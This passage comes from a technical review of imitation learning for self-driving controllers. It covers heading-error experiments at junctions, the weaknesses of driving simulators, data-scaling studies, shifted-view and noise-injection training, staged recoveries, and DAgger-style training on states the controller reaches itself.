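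To test whether heading errors caused failures, they took turns that a model normally passed and moved or rotated the car at the junction entry. They did this with garage, WA-JEPA and their own controller, a retrained version of openpilot. The table shows how many runs then failed:

| Change at the entry | garage | Retrained openpilot | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
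| 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A 4° rotation in the harmful direction made the models fail between a fifth and a third of these turns. The 5 cm shift shows that interfering with the car did not in itself cause these failures. It does not show that position errors are harmless, because it is a much smaller disturbance than the rotation. An uncorrected 4° heading error moves a car 0.7 m sideways over 10 m.

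The second intervention started from failed turns. Gao and colleagues rotated each plan before it reached the tracking controller, to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The typical rotation was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. These corrections rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3. Correcting the car's position as well did not help further. The method needs the human's path, so it can diagnose the fault but could not fix it in a real car.

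These results refine the compounding-error account by showing that error growth depends on where the car is. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed only 33% to 41% of turns on Odyssey, but about nine in ten equally long stretches of straight road. On straight road they behaved like the clone in the lane-keeping example that steers back towards the centre, but inside a junction their corrections were too weak. UniAD and AutoVLA were exceptions, passing only 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

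The failures also began closer to the human's path than the usual account suggests. In failed turns, the car was typically 0.2 to 0.5 m from that path when the model made its first wrong plan, while cars in successful turns were typically more than 0.8 m from it. Being near the recorded positions therefore did not guarantee a good plan.

It is still unclear why the corrections are too weak. Earlier turn commands, more accurate route points and more frequent planning each fixed at most two more failed turns than a control change did. Delaying the first new plans after a rotation caused almost no extra failures, so slow reactions are an unlikely cause. Entering the junction too fast may contribute. Many of these tests used only a few dozen turns, and the harmful direction of rotation differed between models, so there may be no single mechanism.

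### What simulators get wrong

Simulated images can change a controller's behaviour. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports an average error of 0.76 m for UniAD on real images, and 0.82 to 1.15 m on four simulators' images of the same drives. Gao and colleagues checked garage's plans inside AlpaSim junctions and found about 2% of them wrong on both real and rendered images. Poor rendering is therefore unlikely to be the main cause there, but they checked only places where the original camera had been.

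Simulated traffic can be unrealistic too. *NuPlan* (2021) cites evidence that most interventions in one closed-loop simulation occurred because replayed vehicles ignored the controlled car, for example by driving into it. HUGSIM inserts vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers to hit the controlled car. The overall HUGSIM score therefore depends heavily on how the controller reacts to this traffic. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46, although garage passed 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68%. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also criticises HUGSIM's original score for rating the path the controller planned instead of the path the car drove.

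Models also do best on the simulator used in their development. Five of the models in LaWanle, counting the retrained openpilot controller, were developed using one of the three simulators. They passed 64% of the turns on their own simulator and 36% on the other two. A result from one simulator can therefore make a controller look much more capable than it is. Chance also affects the results, since HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, and WA-JEPA's 68% pass rate has a 95% interval of 51% to 83%.

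The simulator's tracking controller also affects the result. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own model passed only 6 of 12 turns it had previously passed. They also had to fix a bug in HUGSIM's tracking controller, which misread the heading it should have followed.

A closed-loop test can also be too easy. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a model without cameras scored 32.2% on the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, compared with 36.4% for DrivoR with cameras. Reporting results for each manoeuvre, as LaWanle does for turns, helps show whether a test contains anything difficult.

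### What real roads add

A test on a real road includes the car's response to its controls. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that the same command can move a real car and a simulated one quite differently because of steering ratio, actuator delays and tyre grip. Real camera images also have no rendering faults, and other drivers react to what the car does.

Researchers can also check a simulator against real drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system three times each on a real road, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with images rebuilt from recordings. The paths in the rebuilt version were closer to the real ones than those in the ordinary simulator. Three runs of each is a small sample, but simulator results would be easier to trust if more studies made this comparison.

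Cao and colleagues describe real-road testing as reliable but expensive, risky and impossible to repeat exactly. Common measures are the distance between interventions and the share of time the car drives itself, which was 98% for PilotNet. Both depend on the route and on how readily the safety driver takes over. Rare failures also take a lot of driving to find. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, driving 1,000 km without one shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three per 1,000 km. By contrast, a car that fails half of its turns has a 99.9% chance of failing at least one of the first ten.

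## Widening the recorded data: more drives, shifted views and staged recoveries

Engineers can try to prevent these failures before the controller drives by changing the data it learns from. They can record more driving, but this adds few examples of returning to the middle of the lane, because careful drivers rarely leave it. Engineers have therefore also altered recordings to show the car off course, and deliberately disturbed the car while the expert drove.

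### More hours of driving

Three industry teams have measured how much extra data helps. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 30,000 hours of real driving in a project with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA's internal recordings from more than ten countries. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers.

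| Study | What grew | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Data, from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations | Error fell about 12% per doubling | Safety and comfort gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | Data, from 16 to 8,192 hours | Error still falling at 8,192 hours | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Computing power, with model and data size chosen to suit | Error fell steadily | Failures fell steadily |

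The open-loop results follow a *power law*. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the average displacement error was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by about 35%, whether the starting point is 10,000 demonstrations or 400,000. Each further improvement takes far more data than the last. Naumann and colleagues estimate that after 8,192 hours of data, cutting the error at the end of the planned path by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000, though their estimates had tended to be optimistic. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the accuracy the smaller one reached with 8,192.

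Driving improved less reliably with more data. Zheng and colleagues tested their controllers in 100 simulated scenes rebuilt from recordings. Navigation and efficiency kept improving, while compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly. Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove before leaving the road in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic. The distance levelled off at around 1 km, which is 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. A bigger planning network did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

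Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo had more encouraging results. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, then briefly retrained models from this series to follow a route and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. Failures fell as a power law as the amount of computation used in training grew.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Waymo's models received the positions of road users from a perception system, so simulated camera images could not affect them. NVIDIA's controller had learned from real images but drove on rendered ones. Waymo's simulator executed the most typical of 128 sampled plans, adjusted for progress, which may have filtered out odd ones. A Waymo test drive failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The two progress conditions measure similarity to the human, which is what imitation trains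 for. The Waymo study covers research models, not the software in Waymo's robotaxis.

The benefit of more data may also depend on the type of controller. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners on five training sets, each about twice the size of the one before. Closed-loop gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for planners that output a single path, as earlier studies had found. A diffusion planner did worse than these with little data, but it overtook them as the data grew and showed no sign of levelling off.

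Extra imitation training can also make a controller worse. When Gao and colleagues removed a block of extra imitation samples from the training of Lao Siji, their adapted openpilot controller, its closed-loop score rose by 0.033. Training it for longer on recorded drives made no clear difference to the score, but caused the car to score zero through its own fault on more drives.

### Adding rare manoeuvres

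If engineers can't collect ten times as much data, they can choose more carefully what to add. Zheng and colleagues divided their recordings into 23 types of scenario and picked two that their controller handled badly, both involving side roads. They added more examples of these two types while keeping the total amount of data the same. Doubling the examples cut the open-loop error in those scenarios by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23% to 33%.

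Doubling a set of 2 million demonstrations means recording 2 million more for an average gain of about 12%. Targeted collection achieved a similar gain where it was most needed with only several hundred or a few thousand new recordings. There seems to be plenty of room for this approach in NVIDIA's data, since 92% of it was lane keeping and only 3% was lane changes.

However, these gains are open-loop. A recording of a human changing lanes smoothly shows the controller what a lane change looks like, but not how to correct one that starts at the wrong angle.

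### Shifted and rotated views

ALVINN was an early system to train on shifted camera images, so the driver did not have to swerve to record off-centre views. Pomerleau made seven copies of each image shifted to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 m, so the furthest showed the road as if the van were 1.75 m from its true position.

For a shifted view to look right, nearby parts of the image have to move further than distant ones. Moving the camera 0.25 m sideways shifts a mark on the road 5 m ahead by about 2.9 degrees in its view, but a mark 50 m ahead by only 0.3 degrees. The method used to shift the image assumes that everything lies on flat ground, so it distorts parked cars and anything else that stands above the road. It also can't show what was hidden from the original camera.

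Each copy also needs a new steering label, because the driver's actual steering would keep the displaced van off-centre. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the rule. The software finds the point that the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, and calculates the steering that would bring the displaced van there. If the van follows a circular arc, the formula is:

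1/r = 2x / D²

Here r is the turning radius, D is the straight-line distance to the point, and x is the point's sideways distance from the line straight ahead of the van. Suppose the driver is driving straight towards a point 20 m ahead. A copy that places the van 1 m to the left gets a right turn with a radius of about 200 m. If the copy instead turns the van 6° to the left without moving it, x is 2.1 m and the radius is about 96 m.

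The version of ALVINN in that paper used random shifts of up to 1.25 m and random rotations of up to 6°. The earlier lane-keeping example shows why rotations are useful. The expert steered by −0.02e − 0.3h, where e is the offset and h the heading error. Shifted copies of perfectly straight driving have an offset but no heading error, so a clone can learn the first term from them but not the second. A clone that learned only −0.02e would steer back towards the centre but not straighten up when it got there. It would swing from side to side about every three seconds, with each swing nearly twice as wide as the last. Real recordings contain some variation in heading, so the effect would usually be milder.

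The shifted copies also added variety to ALVINN's store of training examples. The version with rotations used a different replacement rule from the one described earlier. Each new example replaced one with a similar steering direction, so examples from a long straight road could not displace those from bends.

Shifted copies of an image cannot show surroundings that the driver never recorded. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, so every training image, shifted or not, showed the ditch on that side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

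PilotNet replaced some of the image manipulation with real side cameras. An image from the left camera shows roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were further left, so it can serve as a centre-camera image with a label that steers the car back to the right. Kieto notes that PilotNet's training also included synthetically shifted and rotated views.

### Staging whole scenes

A controller that plans several seconds ahead needs more than a shifted image. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that plain cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. This was despite a perception system that prepared the input and a separate controller that carried out the plans. Their solution at Waymo was to perturb the recorded driving and add terms to the loss:

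loss = distance from the human's driving + penalties for undesirable events + a term that encourages progress

The perturbations and the penalties depend on each other. People hardly ever crash in the recordings, so a plan close to the human's rarely incurs a collision penalty, and the network learns very little from the penalty. But if the example starts with the car displaced towards a parked van, a plan that goes straight ahead will hit the van, and the network can learn from the penalty it incurs. Bansal and colleagues report that each of their changes mattered, and they also used the controller to drive a real car.

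*SimScale* (2025) does something similar for controllers that use cameras. It moves the car away from its recorded position in a simulated scene where other vehicles react, uses a program to generate a demonstration from the new position, and renders the matching camera images. Adding these demonstrations to a fixed set of real recordings raised scores by up to 8.6 points on *navhard*, a difficult two-stage NAVSIM test, and by up to 2.9 points on the ordinary test. Scores kept rising as the simulated data grew.

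*DriveZero* (2026) added SimScale's data to its own training and shows where such gains come from. On navhard, its score rose by 8.3 points in the second stage, which uses displaced views, but fell by 1.8 in the first. This looks worthwhile for a controller that will drift, although training on displaced views naturally helps in a test that uses them. More convincingly, the version with the extra data also had the best result in *DriveZero*'s comparison on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test.

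The human recording doesn't show the correct action for a staged scene, because the human was never in the displaced position and a car that has fallen behind or drifted sideways meets the traffic at a different moment. For Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues therefore used the recording in such states only to determine where in the lane the car should be. When they used the human's speed or exact path as the target instead, the score did not clearly change, but more drives scored zero through the car's own fault.

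### Adding noise while the expert drives

Another way to record recoveries is to make the expert perform them. In DART, a method published in 2017 by Laskey and others, software adds random noise to the expert's actions during recording, and the expert has to correct its effects. DART shapes the noise to resemble the learner's own errors, which requires several rounds of training and recording.

Zhang and colleagues show that one round with simple noise can be enough. At each step of a noisy drive:

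recorded action = u

executed action = u + σz

Here u is the expert's chosen action, z is a random disturbance of size at most 1, and σ sets the noise level. Suppose the expert steers 0.2° right and the noise adds 0.5° left. The car turns 0.3° left, but the log records 0.2° right as the correct action. At the next step the expert reacts to wherever the car ends up, and the log records that reaction too.

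It is important to record u rather than the executed action, because the noise in the executed action would put random errors in the clone's training labels. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the clean actions improved performance at a noise level where training on the noisy ones was disastrous.

Some of the drives should also have no noise at all. Because cars and robots don't respond in exact proportion to their controls, random disturbances can shift the average path slightly even if they average out to zero. A clone trained only on noisy drives would then know little about the expert's normal path. The main guarantee assumes an even split between clean and noisy drives:

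error in control ≤ C × (T/σ²) × training error

Both errors are sums of squared differences over a drive of T steps, and the training error covers both clean and noisy drives. C depends on the system and the controller but not on T. The error therefore grows only in proportion to T, as in the earlier theorem about spread-out recordings.

The guarantee requires an expert who can recover from small disturbances, a system and controllers that respond smoothly, and noise that stays below a limit set by that smoothness. Up to the limit, more noise is better, because larger deviations make the expert's corrections easier to learn. The noise doesn't have to push the system in every direction, because a clone's errors, like the noise, enter through the actions. The deviations that grow fastest under those errors are therefore also the ones that the noise makes most visible in the recordings.

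In the experiments, simple noise did about as well on HalfCheetah as DART and DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner has reached. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than either. None of the experiments involved driving.

Adding this noise is easier in simulation than on a road. In the lane-keeping example, random steering errors of typically 0.5° per step would spread the car about 0.12 m around the lane centre and vary its heading by about 0.75°. The expert's corrections would then typically be 0.25°, five times the size of the clone's steering error and therefore much easier to learn. But at 20 m/s, each random error would produce a sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s², changing ten times a second, and few people would want to drive like that in traffic. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for some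 real robots.

A milder version is to start each recording slightly off course. Kieto began the CARLA recordings up to 0.25 m to the side of the lane centre and up to 3° off the lane's direction. The offsets were meant to vary the routes, but the autopilot also had to correct them, so the training data included its corrections. These may partly explain why the controller sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although it reportedly recovered from deviations much larger than the starting offsets.

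### Do staged recoveries help with real errors?

LaWanle provides a direct test. Uncorrected heading errors inside the junction had spoiled many turns, so the natural remedy was to train on those errors.

Gao and colleagues started with their retrained openpilot controller, which they had already trained in the AlpaSim simulator. They pushed the car off its line near and inside junctions. Inside the junction, the pushes were up to 2° in heading and 0.875 m to the side. A program with access to the map labelled how to return to the line in 9,091 states from the 1.5 seconds after each push. They then trained the controller for 12,000 more steps, drawing a quarter of each batch from these recoveries. They also trained a control version for the same number of steps without any new data.

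They also tried a version in which the route given to the controller was often wrong by up to 3 m, for reasons explained below. The table compares one training run of each:

| Further training | Turns completed after a push, AlpaSim | Ordinary turns passed, Odyssey | Ordinary turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data (control) | 14 of 27 | 60% | 52% |
| Recovery data | 23 of 27 | 58% | 34% |
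| Recovery data with unreliable routes | 21 of 27 | 62% | 44% |

The recovery data taught the controller to correct for a push, but it did not clearly improve undisturbed turns on any of the three simulators, including AlpaSim, where the pushes had taken place. On HUGSIM, the recovery-trained version did clearly worse than the control. The other differences on undisturbed turns were small enough to be due to chance.

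One reason was that the controller had learned to recover by relying too much on the route points. These lay accurately along the lane in the recovery training, so the controller could steer towards them without making much use of its view of the road. When Gao and colleagues moved the route sideways by 1.75 m, the recovery-trained controller's plan moved by 38% of that distance, against 17% for the control. This reliance was a serious weakness on Odyssey, whose route often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original controller had driven cleanly, the recovery-trained version drove only 2 cleanly with Odyssey's own route, but 11 with an accurate one.

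Making the route unreliable during training largely fixed this dependence. The plan then moved by only 18% of the shift, and the controller drove 6 of the 12 turns cleanly. Controllers trained with two other versions of this method, each repeated from three starting points, passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the controllers they started from. Gao and colleagues also trained the control for equally long with no new data, and it improved by 5 points. None of the versions was clearly better than the control, and most of their improvement came from extra training rather than the recovery data.

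It is still unclear why the staged recoveries did not carry over. Push size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first pushes may have been too gentle, since even successful cars on HUGSIM typically entered the junction 2° to 6° off the human's heading. But the later pushes, used with the unreliable routes, ranged from 2° to 15° and did not help either.

A more plausible explanation is that a push is over in an instant, while the cause of a real error often persists. A controller that misestimates the kerb's position will keep steering wrongly until the estimate improves, and learning to return to the lane after a push does not correct the estimate. A pushed car's recent camera images also show normal driving followed by a sudden jump, which a controller that sees several frames could learn to treat as the signal to recover. That signal is absent when a car drifts gradually. LaWanle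 did not test either explanation.

The experiment covers one controller with a frozen image network, and most versions had only one training run. That controller had already been trained on its own mistakes in the simulator, so it may have had less to learn from staged recoveries. For a clone trained only on clean human driving, shifted views and noisy demonstrations are still an easy first step. They should count as an improvement only if the clone also drives better than a version trained for just as long when neither is pushed off course.

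## Training on the states the controller itself reaches

Engineers who stage recoveries have to guess which mistakes a controller will make. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) avoids this by letting the controller drive and then having the expert say what it should have done in the states it reached. Ross and colleagues introduced the method in the paper that describes distribution shift as a difference between two averages.

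### The DAgger algorithm

Write π* for the expert and π̂ᵢ for the controller in round i. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any controller π̂₁.
2. Drive with a mixture of expert and controller. At each step, execute the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the controller's action otherwise.
3. Record every state s reached in these drives of T steps.
4. Ask the expert for π*(s), the right action in each of those states, whoever was driving at the time.
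5. Add the new pairs (s, π*(s)) to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next controller, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds, then keep the controller that does best in validation.

In the first round β is normally 1, so the expert does all the driving and the result is a plain behaviour clone. The simplest version sets β to 0 in every later round, which Ross and colleagues report often works best. Lowering β gradually instead, to 0.5, 0.25 and so on, keeps weak early controllers from filling the dataset with states that a better controller would never visit.

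A single round can supply information missing from the recordings. In the lane-keeping example, the recordings were not enough to work out either coefficient in the expert's steering rule, −0.02e − 0.3h. After three seconds of driving, the clone that makes no corrections is 0.76 m off centre and pointing 1.5° away from the lane direction. The expert's label for that state is a correction of about 1.3°, some 26 times the clone's own steering error of 0.05°. In this noise-free example, labels from any two moments of the drive are enough to work out both coefficients.

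### A guarantee that grows linearly with the horizon

Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of controller π on the states reached in round i, and take the simplest version, in which the learner drives alone after the first round. Retraining on all the data so far has a useful property:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss over all N rounds of the best single controller, chosen with hindsight. The second term, γ_N, is the *regret*, the extra loss from choosing each controller before seeing the states it would reach. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

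The left-hand side averages each controller's loss on its own states, and at least one of the controllers must do as well as that average. DAgger therefore finds a controller with a low loss while driving, which plain cloning cannot promise. Combining this with the earlier bound uTε gives:

cost of the controller ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε_N + a constant

As before, u is the number of mistakes that one wrong action adds to a drive. With T = 1,000, u = 1 and ε_N = 0.0001, the middle term is 0.1 mistakes per drive, whereas the quadratic bound for cloning allowed 100. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because ε_N also covers the awkward states that poor controllers reach and so may be higher than the error rate for cloning. If ε_N were ten times as high, the middle term would be one mistake per drive.

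The guarantee has several conditions:

- The expert must be able to label any state the learner reaches.
- The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again.
- Some single controller must fit the labels from all the rounds, or ε_N will be large.
- The loss must be bounded and strongly convex, which means roughly that it has one minimum with steep enough sides. Regularised linear regression meets this condition, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.
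- The number of rounds must grow roughly in line with u × T, with unlimited drives in each round. With only a few drives per round, the basic proof needs a number of rounds that grows with u²T².

Neural-network controllers therefore use DAgger without its full guarantee. In practice, far fewer rounds than the theory asks for can be enough.

### Steering in Super Tux Kart

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person supplied the correct joystick position, between −1 and 1, for each game image. They trained a linear controller that received the image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering value five times a second, while the kart's speed stayed fixed. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The score was the number of falls per lap.

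Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. They compared three methods over 20 rounds:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Cloning from the person's laps | No improvement as laps were added |
| SMILe, an earlier iterative method | About two falls per lap after 20 rounds |
| DAgger | Almost no falls after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

Like DAgger, SMILe learns from states that the learner reaches, but its final controller picks at random among the controllers from all rounds, including the bad early ones. DAgger's controller also steered more smoothly than SMILe's.

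In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the training data had no examples of standing right next to it. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it then received labels for those states and learned to get out of them. The clone's failure resembles that of the cars that stopped at a light and never moved off, although the recordings used to train the cars did contain a few examples of starting again.

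### Who supplies the labels?

Steering is hard to label without being in control, which is one of two difficulties that matter on a road but are hidden in a racing game. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. If the controller is driving, the person's steering has no effect. Someone who sees the car drifting left may keep turning further right because nothing happens, so the log records a much larger correction than the car needed. The person could label the images afterwards instead, but would have to choose a steering angle from a picture.

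The other difficulty is that DAgger can be dangerous, because it has to let a poor controller make mistakes to collect labels for them. Falling off the track is harmless in a game, but few people would let an early clone drift towards oncoming traffic on a real road.

*Human takeovers* reduce both problems. A safety driver lets the controller drive, takes the wheel when it goes wrong and steers back, so the labels come from someone who is in control of the car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites TakeVLA, which repeatedly updates a driving model from such events. But the correct labels begin only when the person takes over, so the log lacks the right action for the preceding seconds, when a small correction would have been enough. A careful safety driver will also cut short the drives that go furthest wrong.

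The more common solution is to run the whole process in a simulator and use a program as the teacher. The program has access to the true state and can label thousands of queries consistently. In the Mario test, the expert was a planner that could simulate the exact consequences of each move.

A teacher can give labels that the controller can't learn to reproduce if it uses information missing from the controller's input. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van. A program with access to the pedestrian's position would brake early, but the camera image is the same as when nobody is there. Luo and colleagues avoid this by having their program slow to 4 m/s before every parked vehicle of this kind. It doesn't brake for a pedestrian until half a second after the pedestrian becomes visible.

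### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

LaWanle, the study of failed turns, also includes a recent use of DAgger. Gao and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters in openpilot's lane-keeping model. These were in the layers after the frozen image network and in a small added component that takes the route and the car's own motion as input.

The *offline stage* used 10,000 training steps on human drives from nuPlan, including versions with the car's position altered. The *closed-loop stage* had one round in nuPlan scenes and four in AlpaSim. In each round, the newest controller drove through simulated scenes, and a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the line the human had kept in the lane. The labels covered only the path, while the controller kept its own speed, subject to hand-written rules. Each new training run started from openpilot's original weights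 and used the data from all previous rounds. None of the 719 AlpaSim scenes used in this stage were used in the evaluation.

| Controller | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot model | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After the offline stage | 51% | – | – |
| After the closed-loop stage | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Change if its self-reached states are left out | −9 points | −14 points | −15 points |

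The ablation in the last row is the most direct evidence for DAgger, because it removes only the samples labelled from states the controller had reached. The drop in performance was statistically clear on all three simulators, including the two not used for training. The hand-written speed rules did not explain the better turning, since removing them lowered the overall AlpaSim score by 0.122 but did not change the share of turns passed.

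However, those samples account for only 9 of the 25 points gained on AlpaSim between the two stages. The final training also ran for nearly twice as many steps as the offline stage, and it included samples that had no target path and penalised plans for coming too close to obstacles. Either difference may have contributed to the other 16 points.

The evidence of transfer to Odyssey also has limits. Most of the closed-loop stage's gain there came from reaching more junctions. On turns that the controllers from both stages reached, the pass rate rose by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Also, 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes come from the same drives as the training data. Gao and colleagues found no measurable advantage on those scenes, but their test could have detected only a large one. HUGSIM is a cleaner test of transfer, and there the controller improved greatly but still left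 the road in 45% of the turns.

Training on states that the controller reached by its own driving improved its turns, which the staged recoveries described earlier had not clearly done. The method also took little compute by the standards of the field. Collecting the closed-loop data took about 28 hours on one graphics card, and all the training runs together took about 8.

### When better plans led to more collisions

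Training on an expert's states can even make driving worse. Luo and colleagues rebuilt streets from nuScenes recordings, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. For each scene, they made a control scene with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, so that a controller could not succeed by braking in every scene.

Three existing models were trained in two stages. In the open-loop stage, the models learned from images along the rule-based program's drives. After each round, more of the new scenes came from conditions in which the model still failed. In the closed-loop stage, each model drove, and the program supplied a corrected plan from every state the model reached near the pedestrian. Each of these states was accompanied by four real driving samples to keep the model from forgetting ordinary driving. This stage was a form of DAgger, not reinforcement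 learning, because it used no reward.

AutoVLA, which builds a driving controller on a language model that can process images, gave the most striking result. After five open-loop rounds, the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian had risen from 26% to 58%. But when it drove through 163 test scenes, it hit the pedestrian about twice as often as before:

| Model | Stage | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
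|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| | After open-loop training | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| | After closed-loop training | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| | After open-loop training | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| | After closed-loop training | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Original | 0% | 0% |
| | After open-loop training | 0% | 22.7% |
| | After closed-loop training | 1.8% | 42.3% |

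Distribution shift offers a partial explanation. The program had always slowed to 4 m/s by the time it drew level with the parked vehicle, so the open-loop data had no examples of arriving too fast. AutoVLA still failed to plan that slowdown in over 40% of the open-loop checks. This could explain why the training did not help, but not why collisions doubled.

The damage was also limited to AutoVLA. Open-loop training alone greatly reduced ReCogDrive's collisions, and LAW's original record was perfect because the model hardly moved. The closed-loop stage raised the share of safe passages for all three models.

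A test with a real van gave a different ranking. Luo and colleagues had ReCogDrive control the van's speed in an empty car park, where they pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four and the closed-loop version in two. With only five trials each, the difference between four and two could easily be chance. But the closed-loop version also did worse on recorded images from the van, so the difference may be real. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training put too much weight on the first point of each plan, half a second ahead. That point would be of little use on the van, which took about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan.

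### Using the recording as the teacher

Some methods let the controller drift, then use the original recording rather than new labels to work out what it should do next.

*CAT-K* is for controllers that choose each movement from a fixed list. It takes the few movements to which the controller assigns the highest probability and executes the one that ends closest to the recorded position (Hwang, Om and colleagues, *Flow-ERD*, 2026). The controller then trains on the resulting recovery. For example, if a car is 0.5 m left of the recorded path and its three most likely movements would leave it 0.6, 0.5 or 0.3 m to the left, CAT-K picks the 0.3 m one. If all three led further away, even the best of them would be a poor training example.

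*RoaD* extends this idea to controllers with continuous outputs. It samples many rollouts, keeps those that stay closest to the recording and treats them as new demonstrations. In both methods, selection keeps the car near the human's path, so the training states are less extreme than those the controller would reach on its own. Selecting for closeness to the recording can also reject safe driving. For example, if the human passed a parked van, RoaD may discard a rollout in which the controller safely waited behind it. Hwang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such methods reduce errors partly by narrowing the range of behaviour.

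Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, let the car drift freely. Their network predicts several possible six-second paths. During training, the car follows the one closest to the human's path for two seconds, and the network predicts again from wherever the car has ended up. The target is the part of the original recording that remains:

loss = Σₙ λₙ × (mismatch between prediction n and the recording from time 2n seconds onwards)

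Prediction 0 starts from the recorded state, predictions 1 and 2 start from drifted ones, and λₙ sets the weight of each.

They also stop gradients from passing between predictions. Otherwise, training could reduce the second prediction's loss by changing the first so that the car ends up somewhere easy to predict from, instead of teaching the network to recover. Networks trained without stopping the gradients collided least often at exactly the replanning interval used in training. Networks trained with the gradients stopped handled shorter intervals better.

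The table shows the results when the car replanned every half-second:

| Dataset | Collisions, open-loop training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off the road, open-loop training | Off the road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 4.0% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepScenario | 4.5% | 2.9% | 22.3% | 8.6% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 16.7% | 15.1% |

When the car followed a single six-second plan without replanning, the two kinds of training gave similar results on nuScenes. The results differed when the car replanned often, because each new prediction started from the errors of the last. The closed-loop version was still somewhat affected, colliding on nuScenes in 2.4% of cases when it replanned every two seconds and 3.1% when it replanned every half-second.

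The recorded trajectory can be a bad target for a car that has drifted from it. If the car is 1 m to the side and the next recorded point is half a second away, it must accelerate sideways at about 8 m/s² to reach that point, which is close to the tyres' limit. A car that has fallen behind may have to speed to catch up, or follow the recording through a traffic light that has since turned red. Other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so a gap that was safe for the human may have closed.

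Yadav and colleagues looked for abrupt corrections and did not find them. Excessive jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) was rarer after closed-loop training, at 0.10% compared with 0.44%. But their drives lasted only six seconds, which limits how far a car can fall behind. For longer drives, the Lao Siji approach seems safer because it takes only the position in the lane from the recording.

### Replacing the labels with a reward

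Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target action, only a reward for how the car drives. Engineers can apply it after cloning or alternate between the two. Canevaro and colleagues describe BC-SAC, the method in Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), as alternating cloning with reinforcement learning on safety-related rewards, mainly to correct the cloned controller.

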